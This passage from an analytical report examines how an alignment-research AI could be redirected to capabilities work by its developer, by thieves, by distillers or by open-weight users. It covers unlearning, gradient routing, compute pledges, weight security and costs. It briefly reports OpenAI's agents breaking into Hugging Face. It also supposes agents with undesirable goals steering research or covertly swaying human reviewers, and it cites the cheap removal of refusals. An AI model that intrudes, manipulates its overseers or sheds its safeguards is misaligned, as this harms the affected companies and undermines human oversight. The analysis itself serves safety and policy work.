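Here α controls how much of the old model the developer throws away, and β controls the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the model starts again from random weights. A larger α slows relearning but requires more distillation to repair the model. In the Korean experiment, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, but the arithmetic experiment needed at least 0.55.

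Models treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues used 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining and had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. For a frontier model, that much computation would still be very expensive. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and could apply unlearning to the large model first. This would suit a small public model better than an alignment-research AI, since a developer would probably want its best model for research.

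The method was also less successful on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's two-billion-weight Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other defences had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with the original data and more computing power might get a better result.

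### Separate modules

A developer who wants one model with a skill and another without it would normally have to train two. Gradient routing avoids this by controlling which weights learn from which text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used an early version to confine biology to a removable part of a model trained on Wikipedia. Removing that part gave a better balance between losing biology and keeping everything else than either of two data filters, one that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

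Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed a version called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a small module for each specialised subject to every layer of the model. General text trains the model in the usual way. For virology text, for example, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the module, but it updates the general weights only some of the time, about half in the experiment with real subjects. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore builds up in the module, which the developer can delete after training.

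The general weights also have to work without the modules. Roland and colleagues therefore occasionally switch on a random module while training the model on general text, so that it learns to work both with and without one.

They measure performance by compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means that it does as well as that ordinary model did halfway through its training. In their smallest experiment, models learned from children's stories on 48 topics, and the researchers removed some of four chosen topics. They then tried to restore each removed topic by fine-tuning on 128 short passages:

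| Method | Other stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| Filtering, with an add-on for each topic | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |

The last column follows from the others:

share recovered = (ratio after fine-tuning − ratio before) / (1 − ratio before)

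Unlearning clearly did worst. GRAM and filtering scored too closely to rank, given the variation between runs. Keeping the topics in small add-ons seems to have worked best, but those models were also worse at other stories. Filtered models still reached 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because predicting a children's story takes mostly the same knowledge whatever the topic. They also improved after fine-tuning. They had no hidden knowledge of the topics to recover, so the improvement came from what the 128 passages taught them.

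GRAM gave similar results with real text. Roland and colleagues built modules for virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, and deleting a module removed the knowledge about as effectively as filtering. They could produce 16 combinations of modules from a single training run. They then tested models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on removed subjects and recovered less when fine-tuned with a fixed amount of text. These measures are relative, though, and Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

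GRAM can keep a skill out of a released model only if the developer deletes the module before releasing the weights. If the module is merely switched off, anyone who has the weights can switch it back on and restore the skill without retraining. If the developer keeps the complete model on its servers for trusted users, someone who steals that model gets every module too.

Roland and colleagues do not know how GRAM interacts with post-training. This matters for a research agent, which would probably learn much of its research skill in post-training, after the modules have formed. They measured how well the models predict text but did not test them on practical work. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

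### From biology to AI research

Most of the evidence comes from tests of factual knowledge. A model that has never read about a virus cannot easily work out how it behaves, because that knowledge comes from laboratory experiments. In AI research, however, a model that can write code can run the experiments itself. It can try a training method on a small model and see whether the score improves, which took Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs) about half an hour per idea. Filtering every paper about a method out of the training data would not stop such a model from rediscovering it.

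The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly warns that models trained on filtered data may still piece together a dangerous ability from the harmless data that remains. Under Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge or keep learning after their release. The reply was that it would, because a model that has to read a lot of virology before it can help needs more computation than one that already knows it, and the developer of a closed model can watch what it reads. These advantages are smaller for a research agent. AARs already survey the literature at the start of each run, so reading a few more papers would take little extra computation, and nobody can monitor an agent that runs on a private copy of the weights.

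In experiments, Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, and Roland and colleagues removed skill in Lisp while keeping other programming languages. The arithmetic result is encouraging because the model lost multiplication but kept addition, which multiplication builds on. A developer might likewise remove advanced capabilities-research skills and keep the ordinary machine learning skills beneath them. But these experiments used tiny models and carefully sorted data. Research is harder to sort than arithmetic, because a paper on making training more stable, for example, could help both an alignment team and a capabilities team.

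Alignment experiments need programming, statistics and a good understanding of how models learn, which are also the main skills of a capabilities researcher. Roland and colleagues caution that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can do so, and give the example of attacking and defending computer systems. The overlap between alignment and capabilities research is probably at least as large.

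Another of Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories gives an idea of what separation costs. They varied how often text on the specialised topics could change the general weights:

| How often the general weights learned from specialised topics | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Sharing made the model better at everything, including the topics the researchers wanted to remove. Strict separation removed those topics more thoroughly but left the model worse at everything else. An alignment-research AI can learn far more from papers and code about AI than a model that writes other stories can learn from stories about aliens, so strict separation would probably hurt the alignment-research AI's performance more.

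The developer would also have to sort the data. Useful text about training models is spread across papers, code repositories, manuals and forum posts, and much of it covers several subjects at once. GRAM works better than filtering when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, because the modules also absorbed much of the unlabelled text on their subjects. However, they removed labels at random, whereas mistakes in sorting AI research would be concentrated in documents near the line between alignment and capabilities. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question.

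### Which skills might come out

Some parts of capabilities research overlap less with alignment research than others:

| Skill | Does an alignment researcher need it? | Where could an actor get the missing knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and statistics | Constantly | It would not be missing |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In most experiments on models | It would not be missing |
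| Pretraining on thousands of chips | Occasionally | Published papers and code, but practice is expensive |
| Designing accelerators | Hardly ever | Textbooks and papers, though companies keep many details secret |
| A developer's unpublished methods | When working on that developer's own systems | Only from the developer or its staff |

Large-scale pretraining includes spreading a job over many machines, recovering when some fail, and predicting a large run's results from small ones. An agent trying to make a four-billion-weight model less sycophantic needs none of these skills. The closest evidence that a developer could remove them comes from GRAM's cybersecurity module, which was trained on papers about security, networking and operating systems. People who build training systems also need to understand networking and operating systems. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting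 the text of such papers, but nobody tested whether it had become worse at building anything.

Pretraining techniques are also harder to rediscover by experiment than post-training techniques, because some problems appear only in very large runs. An agent with one chip could not learn to solve these problems by trial and error, but it could still read about them. An actor able to afford thousands of chips could probably also afford engineers who know how to use them.

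Skill at accelerator design may be easier to remove, because accelerator design is an engineering field with its own literature and tools, and Casper and colleagues found that filtering works better on whole fields than on niche topics. The same finding suggests that pretraining skill would be harder to remove, since pretraining is closer to a niche within machine learning. Skill at writing fast code for existing chips would be harder to remove than skill at designing new ones, because writing such code looks much like other programming.

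An outsider could restore every skill in the table from public sources except the developer's unpublished methods. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp partly to represent the specialised code inside a company, and their results suggest that a module could store such code separately from general programming skill. The developer could also leave its internal code and research notes out of the training data, and supply them in the prompt when the agent needed them for alignment work on the company's systems. An outsider who obtained the weights would then have a capable research model without the company's secrets.

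Complete success with all three would still leave the model able to do a good deal of capabilities research. It could improve small models through post-training and speed up training code, the tasks on which AI agents have so far shown the most progress. Removing these skills as well would probably leave the model unable to run alignment experiments.

None of these experiments tried to remove the skill for AI research. The Frontier Model Forum lists AI systems that do AI research on their own as one of three main areas of risk, but its examples of filtering come from chemistry, biology, weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have come closest with Claude Fable 5.2, reportedly using training to limit some skills that could speed up AI development. It is unclear whether that training removed the skills or only taught the model not to use them. If it only taught the model not to use them,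 the evidence on unlearning suggests that fine-tuning could quickly restore them.

Researchers could run a small version of the experiment by giving a model one module for text and code about large-scale training and another for chip design, then deleting both modules and giving the model the usual post-training. They would compare it with an unrestricted model on alignment experiments and on engineering problems from large training runs, and measure how much fine-tuning or reading it needed to catch up. If the model without the modules did equally well on the alignment experiments but stayed behind on the engineering problems, at least some capabilities skill would be separable from alignment-research skill.

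## Redirection by the developer

Trained refusals and missing skills make redirection harder for outsiders, but they barely hinder the developer, which controls every version of the model and whose staff choose the tasks. The developer already has access, and modification requires no more than a new briefing and scorer, or a switch to another copy of the model.

The developer might not think of moving the AI to capabilities research as redirection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's goal as an automated researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment, and says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". If one system does both jobs, the company redirects it by changing how many copies and chips work on each.

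Restricting a single model would do little to prevent this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, then unreleased, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the company cut the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2%. It raised the allocation to other models by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the cut. These figures imply the relative size of the two groups beforehand:

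0.172 × other models = 0.85 × 0.592 × Astra-class models

Other models therefore had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra-class ones, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that researchers respond to new controls by finding other uses for the computing power. If a company barred its alignment-research AI from capabilities work, its researchers could likewise do that work with another model.

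### Research agents inside the companies

Anthropic grades the automation of its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. By the company's count, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains that "leads" means AL4, where agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. In more than 90% of the work, Claude does at least large chunks under close direction. Anthropic says that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. In August, it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

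OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, so for now its staff decide how much of this effort goes to alignment.

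METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup in capabilities progress at Anthropic is the best outside evidence of what such agents achieve. METR had access to the company's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and compared the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true speedup could be as low as 1.3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speedup from the latest model at up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

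METR's estimate relies on tasks that are easy to verify, which METR cautions could exaggerate the real improvement. Much alignment research is harder to score, so the same method could not easily show whether that research had also doubled its pace.

### The missing split between alignment and capabilities

None of these figures separates alignment research from capabilities research. OpenAI sorts its agents' output by phase of work (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating), and an experiment on honesty goes through the same phases as one on mathematical skill. Anthropic publishes its automation levels only as totals. Neither company appears to have published how it divides its agents' labour or its computing power between the two.

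The same total could reflect very different divisions of the agents' work between alignment and other research. For example, if a tenth of a company's AI research is alignment research and agents lead 26% of all its AI research, they could be leading all of the alignment research and about 18% of the rest, or none of the alignment research and about 29% of the rest.

METR originally planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic allocates to safety as part of its assessment of the company, but this check was removed from the scope midway, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who do not say why. The plan suggests that METR thought such a check was possible.

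### Incentives on both sides

Competition gives a developer a strong reason to put its best research agents on capabilities. Anthropic expects that once frontier models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". In November, the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* calls this possibly the biggest public offering ever. The new shareholders would presumably want Anthropic to stay ahead.

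Competition also gives a developer a reason to remove the people who check what the agents are doing. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / (human share + agents' share / agents' speedup)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster than people, the whole process runs about 3.6 times faster. At 90% it runs 5.3 times faster, and at 100% ten times, so each human step the company automates increases the speed by more than the one before. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Some of that time is spent waiting for approvals that could keep an alignment agent on its assignment.

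A developer can also argue that capabilities research serves safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, quotes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". The argument has some merit, because a company that falls behind may have less influence over the industry and weaker models to study. But it has no obvious limit, since it would justify moving agents from alignment to capabilities whenever a rival came close, which is also when the developer would be most tempted to do so.

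However, companies have reputations to protect and need models that customers can trust. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

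These pressures favour the alignment research that customers and regulators will notice. A company has a commercial reason to fix a model that ignores instructions or attacks other companies' computers. It has less commercial reason to study faults that might appear only in much more powerful systems, which is a large part of what an alignment-research AI is supposed to do.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic also called in June 2026 for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In September, Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

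Amodei called for a slowdown in the middle of METR's assessment, when Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because he wanted companies to slow down together, and one that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. But a company can evidently want a general slowdown and still use its agents to improve its models faster in the meantime.

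### Pledges and policies

Of the well-known commitments, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to the superalignment team comes closest to dividing resources between alignment and capabilities. The pledge covered only the computing power secured to date, though, so the share would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be worth this much after three years:

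20% / 2³ = 2.5% of the total

The pledge also did not limit what OpenAI could do with an automated alignment researcher once it had built one, and it gave outsiders no way to check whether the team received its chips. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%.

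Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also complains that a second, weaker document, Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", contains nothing binding about internal deployment. That gap matters here because an alignment-research AI would do most of its work inside the company.

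The policy's most relevant provision for redirection is a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach this threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic already has. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up progress and doesn't restrict which kind of research agents do, so a company could stay below it with all its agents working on capabilities.

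Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time any model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the definition was missing. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, though it lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023.

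Outsiders have had some success in checking Anthropic's claims under the policy. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR also noted that much of the evidence was not public. According to KSL, METR later compared the public risk report from August with internal data, which it could see only because Anthropic gave it access, and found that the report "overall understates" the acceleration.

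The evaluators whom Anthropic promised to embed in September 2026 will have more regular access. Six METR employees will have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They will not have access to user data, legal matters or model architecture. METR will publish its analysis of risk levels, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. OpenAI has said it will also admit outside evaluators. These arrangements don't limit what an internal model may research, but evaluators with this access could probably find out what the agents are working on, and could publish it if the redaction rules allowed.

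The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The auditor could in principle examine how a company divides its research between alignment and capabilities, but the accord's main terms don't require any particular division. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed legal rules largely stop short of requiring companies to disclose how much of their research they have handed to AI agents, let alone for what purpose.

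### What a checkable commitment would look like

A company could promise that at least 30% of the computing power its research agents use each quarter will go to alignment research. The promise would have to cover every internal model, because researchers can move work from a restricted model to an unrestricted one. It would also have to be based on current use, so that alignment research's share would not shrink as it did under OpenAI's pledge. A limit on one alignment-research AI would be easier to announce, but on its own it would reveal very little about how much capabilities research the company was doing.

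Developers already keep much of the necessary data. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues work out from this that the company's most-used internal platform produces some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Monitors look for harmful behaviour, but a similar system could label each transcript by the purpose of the work, and people could check a random sample of the labels. The sample would not need to be large:

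sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share of transcripts that concern alignment and e is the margin of error. In the worst case, where p is 0.5, about 2,400 transcripts are enough to estimate the share to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Reviewing them at 50 a week would take nearly a year, though sorting a transcript by purpose should usually be quicker than investigating it for misconduct.

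Counting transcripts would give a short chat the same weight as a training run on thousands of chips, so the company would also need records of compute use. OpenAI's figures for August show that it can track chips by model from week to week. Anthropic gave METR data on training compute in many areas of its work. Each job would also need a label for its purpose, which the person or agent starting the job could supply.

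The labels are the weak point because so much post-training serves both alignment and capabilities. A company could use a third category for mixed work and publish a range. If 10% of the computing power went to clearly alignment work, 60% to clearly capabilities work and 30% to work that is both, alignment's share would be between 10% and 40%. That is imprecise but far better than no figure. If the mixed category kept growing, an auditor would know to check it for relabelled capabilities research.

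An auditor could also test the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. To test for redirection, the auditor could plant capabilities jobs labeled as alignment work and count how many the reviewers miss.

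Reviewers may be easy to influence if the agents propose the research and describe its purpose. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The same weakness could allow redirection that nobody at the company had chosen. If agents with undesirable goals set the direction of research, they could use chips to improve their own hacking skills, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can allocate on their own, and which decisions only people can make.

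Publishing the results would also be difficult. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing training methods, but a much weaker one to publishing the share of chips that goes to alignment, which would not help a rival train anything.

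A company with a good reason for secrecy could report confidentially to a government. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, should set the standard for such reports, and that independent assessors should examine them. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report their automation levels. Either scheme could detect redirection only if it included a question about purpose.

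It would also need a consequence for a company that misses its figure. Two bills before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over AI in grave circumstances. Officials would be unlikely to use such powers against a company for devoting 20% of its agents' computing power to alignment after promising 30%. A smaller penalty might be more credible, such as a fine or a ban on new capabilities runs until the company had made up the difference.

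## Redirection by thieves and by users of open-weight models

A company's promise about how it will use its research agents doesn't bind anyone else who gets hold of the model. Someone who steals the weights or downloads an open-weight model can set it to any task. A customer may also be able to train a second model on the first one's answers and use that instead. These actors need very different amounts of money and effort to get access, and access often adds more to the total than any safeguard inside the model.

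### How hard it is to steal weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A company at SL3 should be able to protect its weights from attackers in the third class.

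| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Budget for one operation, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those powers' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

The experts mostly agreed about what the weaker attackers can do, but their opinions on state operations varied much more. RAND warns that the estimates may be too low, partly because most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

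*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It says a primary use for SL5 is protecting an AI company that is approaching fully automated AI research. It argues that by that stage a model's value comes more from the research it does inside the company than from serving customers, so rival states have strong reasons to steal it.

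Their draft keeps the weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Only approved code can run there. Research agents run their experiments elsewhere on the network, so they can work without anyone opening the enclave to them. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection makes it slow to copy anything as large as a frontier model:

time to copy = size of the weights / permitted rate

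At 100 kilobytes per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take about 231 days to transfer, while a page of text would take a fraction of a second. The same limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, and developers may not accept that. The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so they could arrive before the protection designed for them.

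Anthropic claims much weaker security than SL5 for Claude Mythos 5. It protects the model with ASL-3 security, which it introduced in 2025 mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. That aim is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that a determined, well-resourced state actor "could have a significant chance of accessing unsafeguarded Mythos 5 biological capabilities", for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such actors were prioritising these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

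That statement concerns biology, and Anthropic gave no such estimate for AI research. But anyone who stole the weights would get the model's AI research skills along with its biology skills. Those research skills were still limited in June, but METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold speedup suggests that Anthropic's newer internal models would be more useful to a thief.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and both leaks seem to have started with people who had authorised access. This suggests that a model can leak without a sophisticated attacker.

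### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't steal a model may still be able to copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. In a letter dated 10 June and seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based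 AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind these accusations. Anthropic also has an interest in making them, because it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls that restrict their supply of chips. It says other companies corroborated some of its findings.

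Anthropic says the three campaigns it described in February concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, all of which a research agent needs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Collecting answers costs little compared with training a frontier model:

cost of answers = number of answers × average length × price

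The 28.8 million answers would have cost about $1.4 million if they averaged 2,000 tokens each and the price was $25 per million tokens. Records of long agent sessions could cost many times more, and anyone copying a model this way also needs a base model and the chips to train it. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that limits on chip exports therefore also limit copying.

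As TweakTown points out, the alleged Alibaba campaign collected Claude's responses, not its weights, source code or training data. A copy made from such responses is a different model trained to imitate the original on selected tasks, and it may be much weaker on others.

The copy doesn't come with the developer's instructions or classifiers, and Anthropic says it is unlikely to retain the safeguards built into the original. The company published no test of this claim, but it is plausible for trained refusals, because a model learns to refuse from examples of refusals, and someone collecting useful answers to train the copy has no reason to include them.

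Missing skills are different, because the original cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks. Lee and colleagues relied on this when they distilled unlearned models, and the copies were slow to relearn what their teachers had lost. If a developer had really removed some capabilities-research skill from an alignment-research AI, a copier would have to get that skill elsewhere, though the copier's own base model might already have it.

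A copier might not need to ask about capabilities research. When an automated alignment researcher (AAR) runs an experiment, the record includes planning, training code and analysis that a capabilities researcher could also learn from. If alignment work teaches the skills of planning, coding and analysis well, a classifier that blocks only capabilities requests would do little to prevent copying.

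Anthropic says Fable 5 has a separate classifier for distillation attempts. For now, developers have to do most of this policing themselves. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that American export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

### Open weights and the four-month gap

Open-weight models are free to download, and the developer can't take back the copies. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation showed that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month and their copies would have kept working.

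If researchers found an easy way to redirect an open-weight alignment-research AI, the developer could publish a more resistant version, but anyone who wanted to redirect the model would keep the old one. The developer would therefore need to find the weakness before release. It could do so by trying to redirect the model and measuring how well the result does capabilities research. Testing only the original model would not be enough because, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues, such tests provide little information about the versions that other people make from it. Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing models in stages, starting with limited access that the developer can still withdraw.

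A permanent release matters less once better models are freely available. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of 6 to 12 months. The gap has probably narrowed, but these estimates may not all measure it in the same way.

Four months can make a large difference to research ability. Claude's PostTrainBench score rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At that rate, a model four months behind Opus 4.6 would score about 14%, compared with 23% for Opus 4.6. This estimate assumes that progress is steady and that open-weight models are as far behind in research as they are in general.

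Users may be able to make up some of the difference. After Gao and colleagues' training, an open-weight model came within about four points of Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. But they had trained it on similar tasks, so it is probably further behind Opus 4.8 in research generally than the benchmark suggests.

An alignment-research AI built on an ordinary open-weight model might offer little that free general models don't. But if a developer released one as good as the best closed models, every user would immediately have a model about four months ahead of other open-weight models. Redirecting it would then be worthwhile, especially for people whom closed developers refuse to serve. The advantage would shrink as other open-weight models caught up, but by then users could have used the model to build something better.

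The gap is also a rough measure of what a thief gains. Stealing a closed model already on sale would put the thief about four months ahead of what anyone can download, and stealing an unreleased model would add the time until its release. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, a four-month lead covers as much progress as eight months did before.

Distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend in significant part on what they extracted from American models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives more weight to DeepSeek's own achievement, citing its R1 model as evidence that chip and access restrictions alone cannot prevent capable models from emerging. If Anthropic is right, better protection against copying would widen the gap and make theft more valuable.

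### What each actor would pay

To compare the actors, suppose each wants 100 research agents to work around the clock for a year. Running the agents isn't part of the redirection cost, but including it shows how much the other costs matter:

total cost = access + modification + (agents × hours × cost per agent-hour)

Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study cost $22 per agent-hour, including model use and small experiments. At that rate, the team would cost:

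100 × 8,760 × $22 = about $19 million

The comparison takes the cost of modification to be $200, which is what Lermen and colleagues spent on removing refusals. It takes the cost of a thief's access to be the budget of the weakest class of attacker that the developer's security is not designed to withstand. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both date from 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so $200 million is a low estimate for training a comparable model today.

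| Actor | Access | Modification or training | 100 agents for a year | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | A new briefing and scorer | $19 million | Running the agents |
| Open-weight user | None | About $200 | $19 million | Running the agents |
| Thief facing SL3 security | Up to $10 million | About $200 | $19 million | Running the agents |
| Thief facing SL4 security | Up to $1 billion | About $200 | $19 million | Probably access |
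| Actor training its own model | None | At least $200 million | $19 million | Training |

Modification is never the largest cost, even at $640,000, the earlier estimate for unlocking a model so advanced that no other model could teach it. Even in Wen and colleagues' study, which used 800 agent-hours, running the agents cost about 90 times as much as removing the refusals would have. A safeguard that made modification a thousand times more expensive would add only $200,000 to the total.

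Security makes a much larger difference to thieves. SL3 security is not designed to withstand a state operation costing $10 million, a twentieth of the assumed cost of training. Reaching SL4 would rule out operations of that size and could force the thief to spend far more, perhaps more than it would cost to train a similar model.

An attempt may also fail, so the thief has to consider the chance of success:

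expected cost of access = cost of an attempt / chance of success

At $10 million an attempt, a thief with a 5% chance of success would expect to spend $200 million before succeeding, the same as on training. With a better chance, theft is cheaper. Real costs may be lower for states because, according to RAND, they have already paid for many of the tools and people and can use them again. But a failed attempt could also harm diplomatic relations, which these figures don't include.

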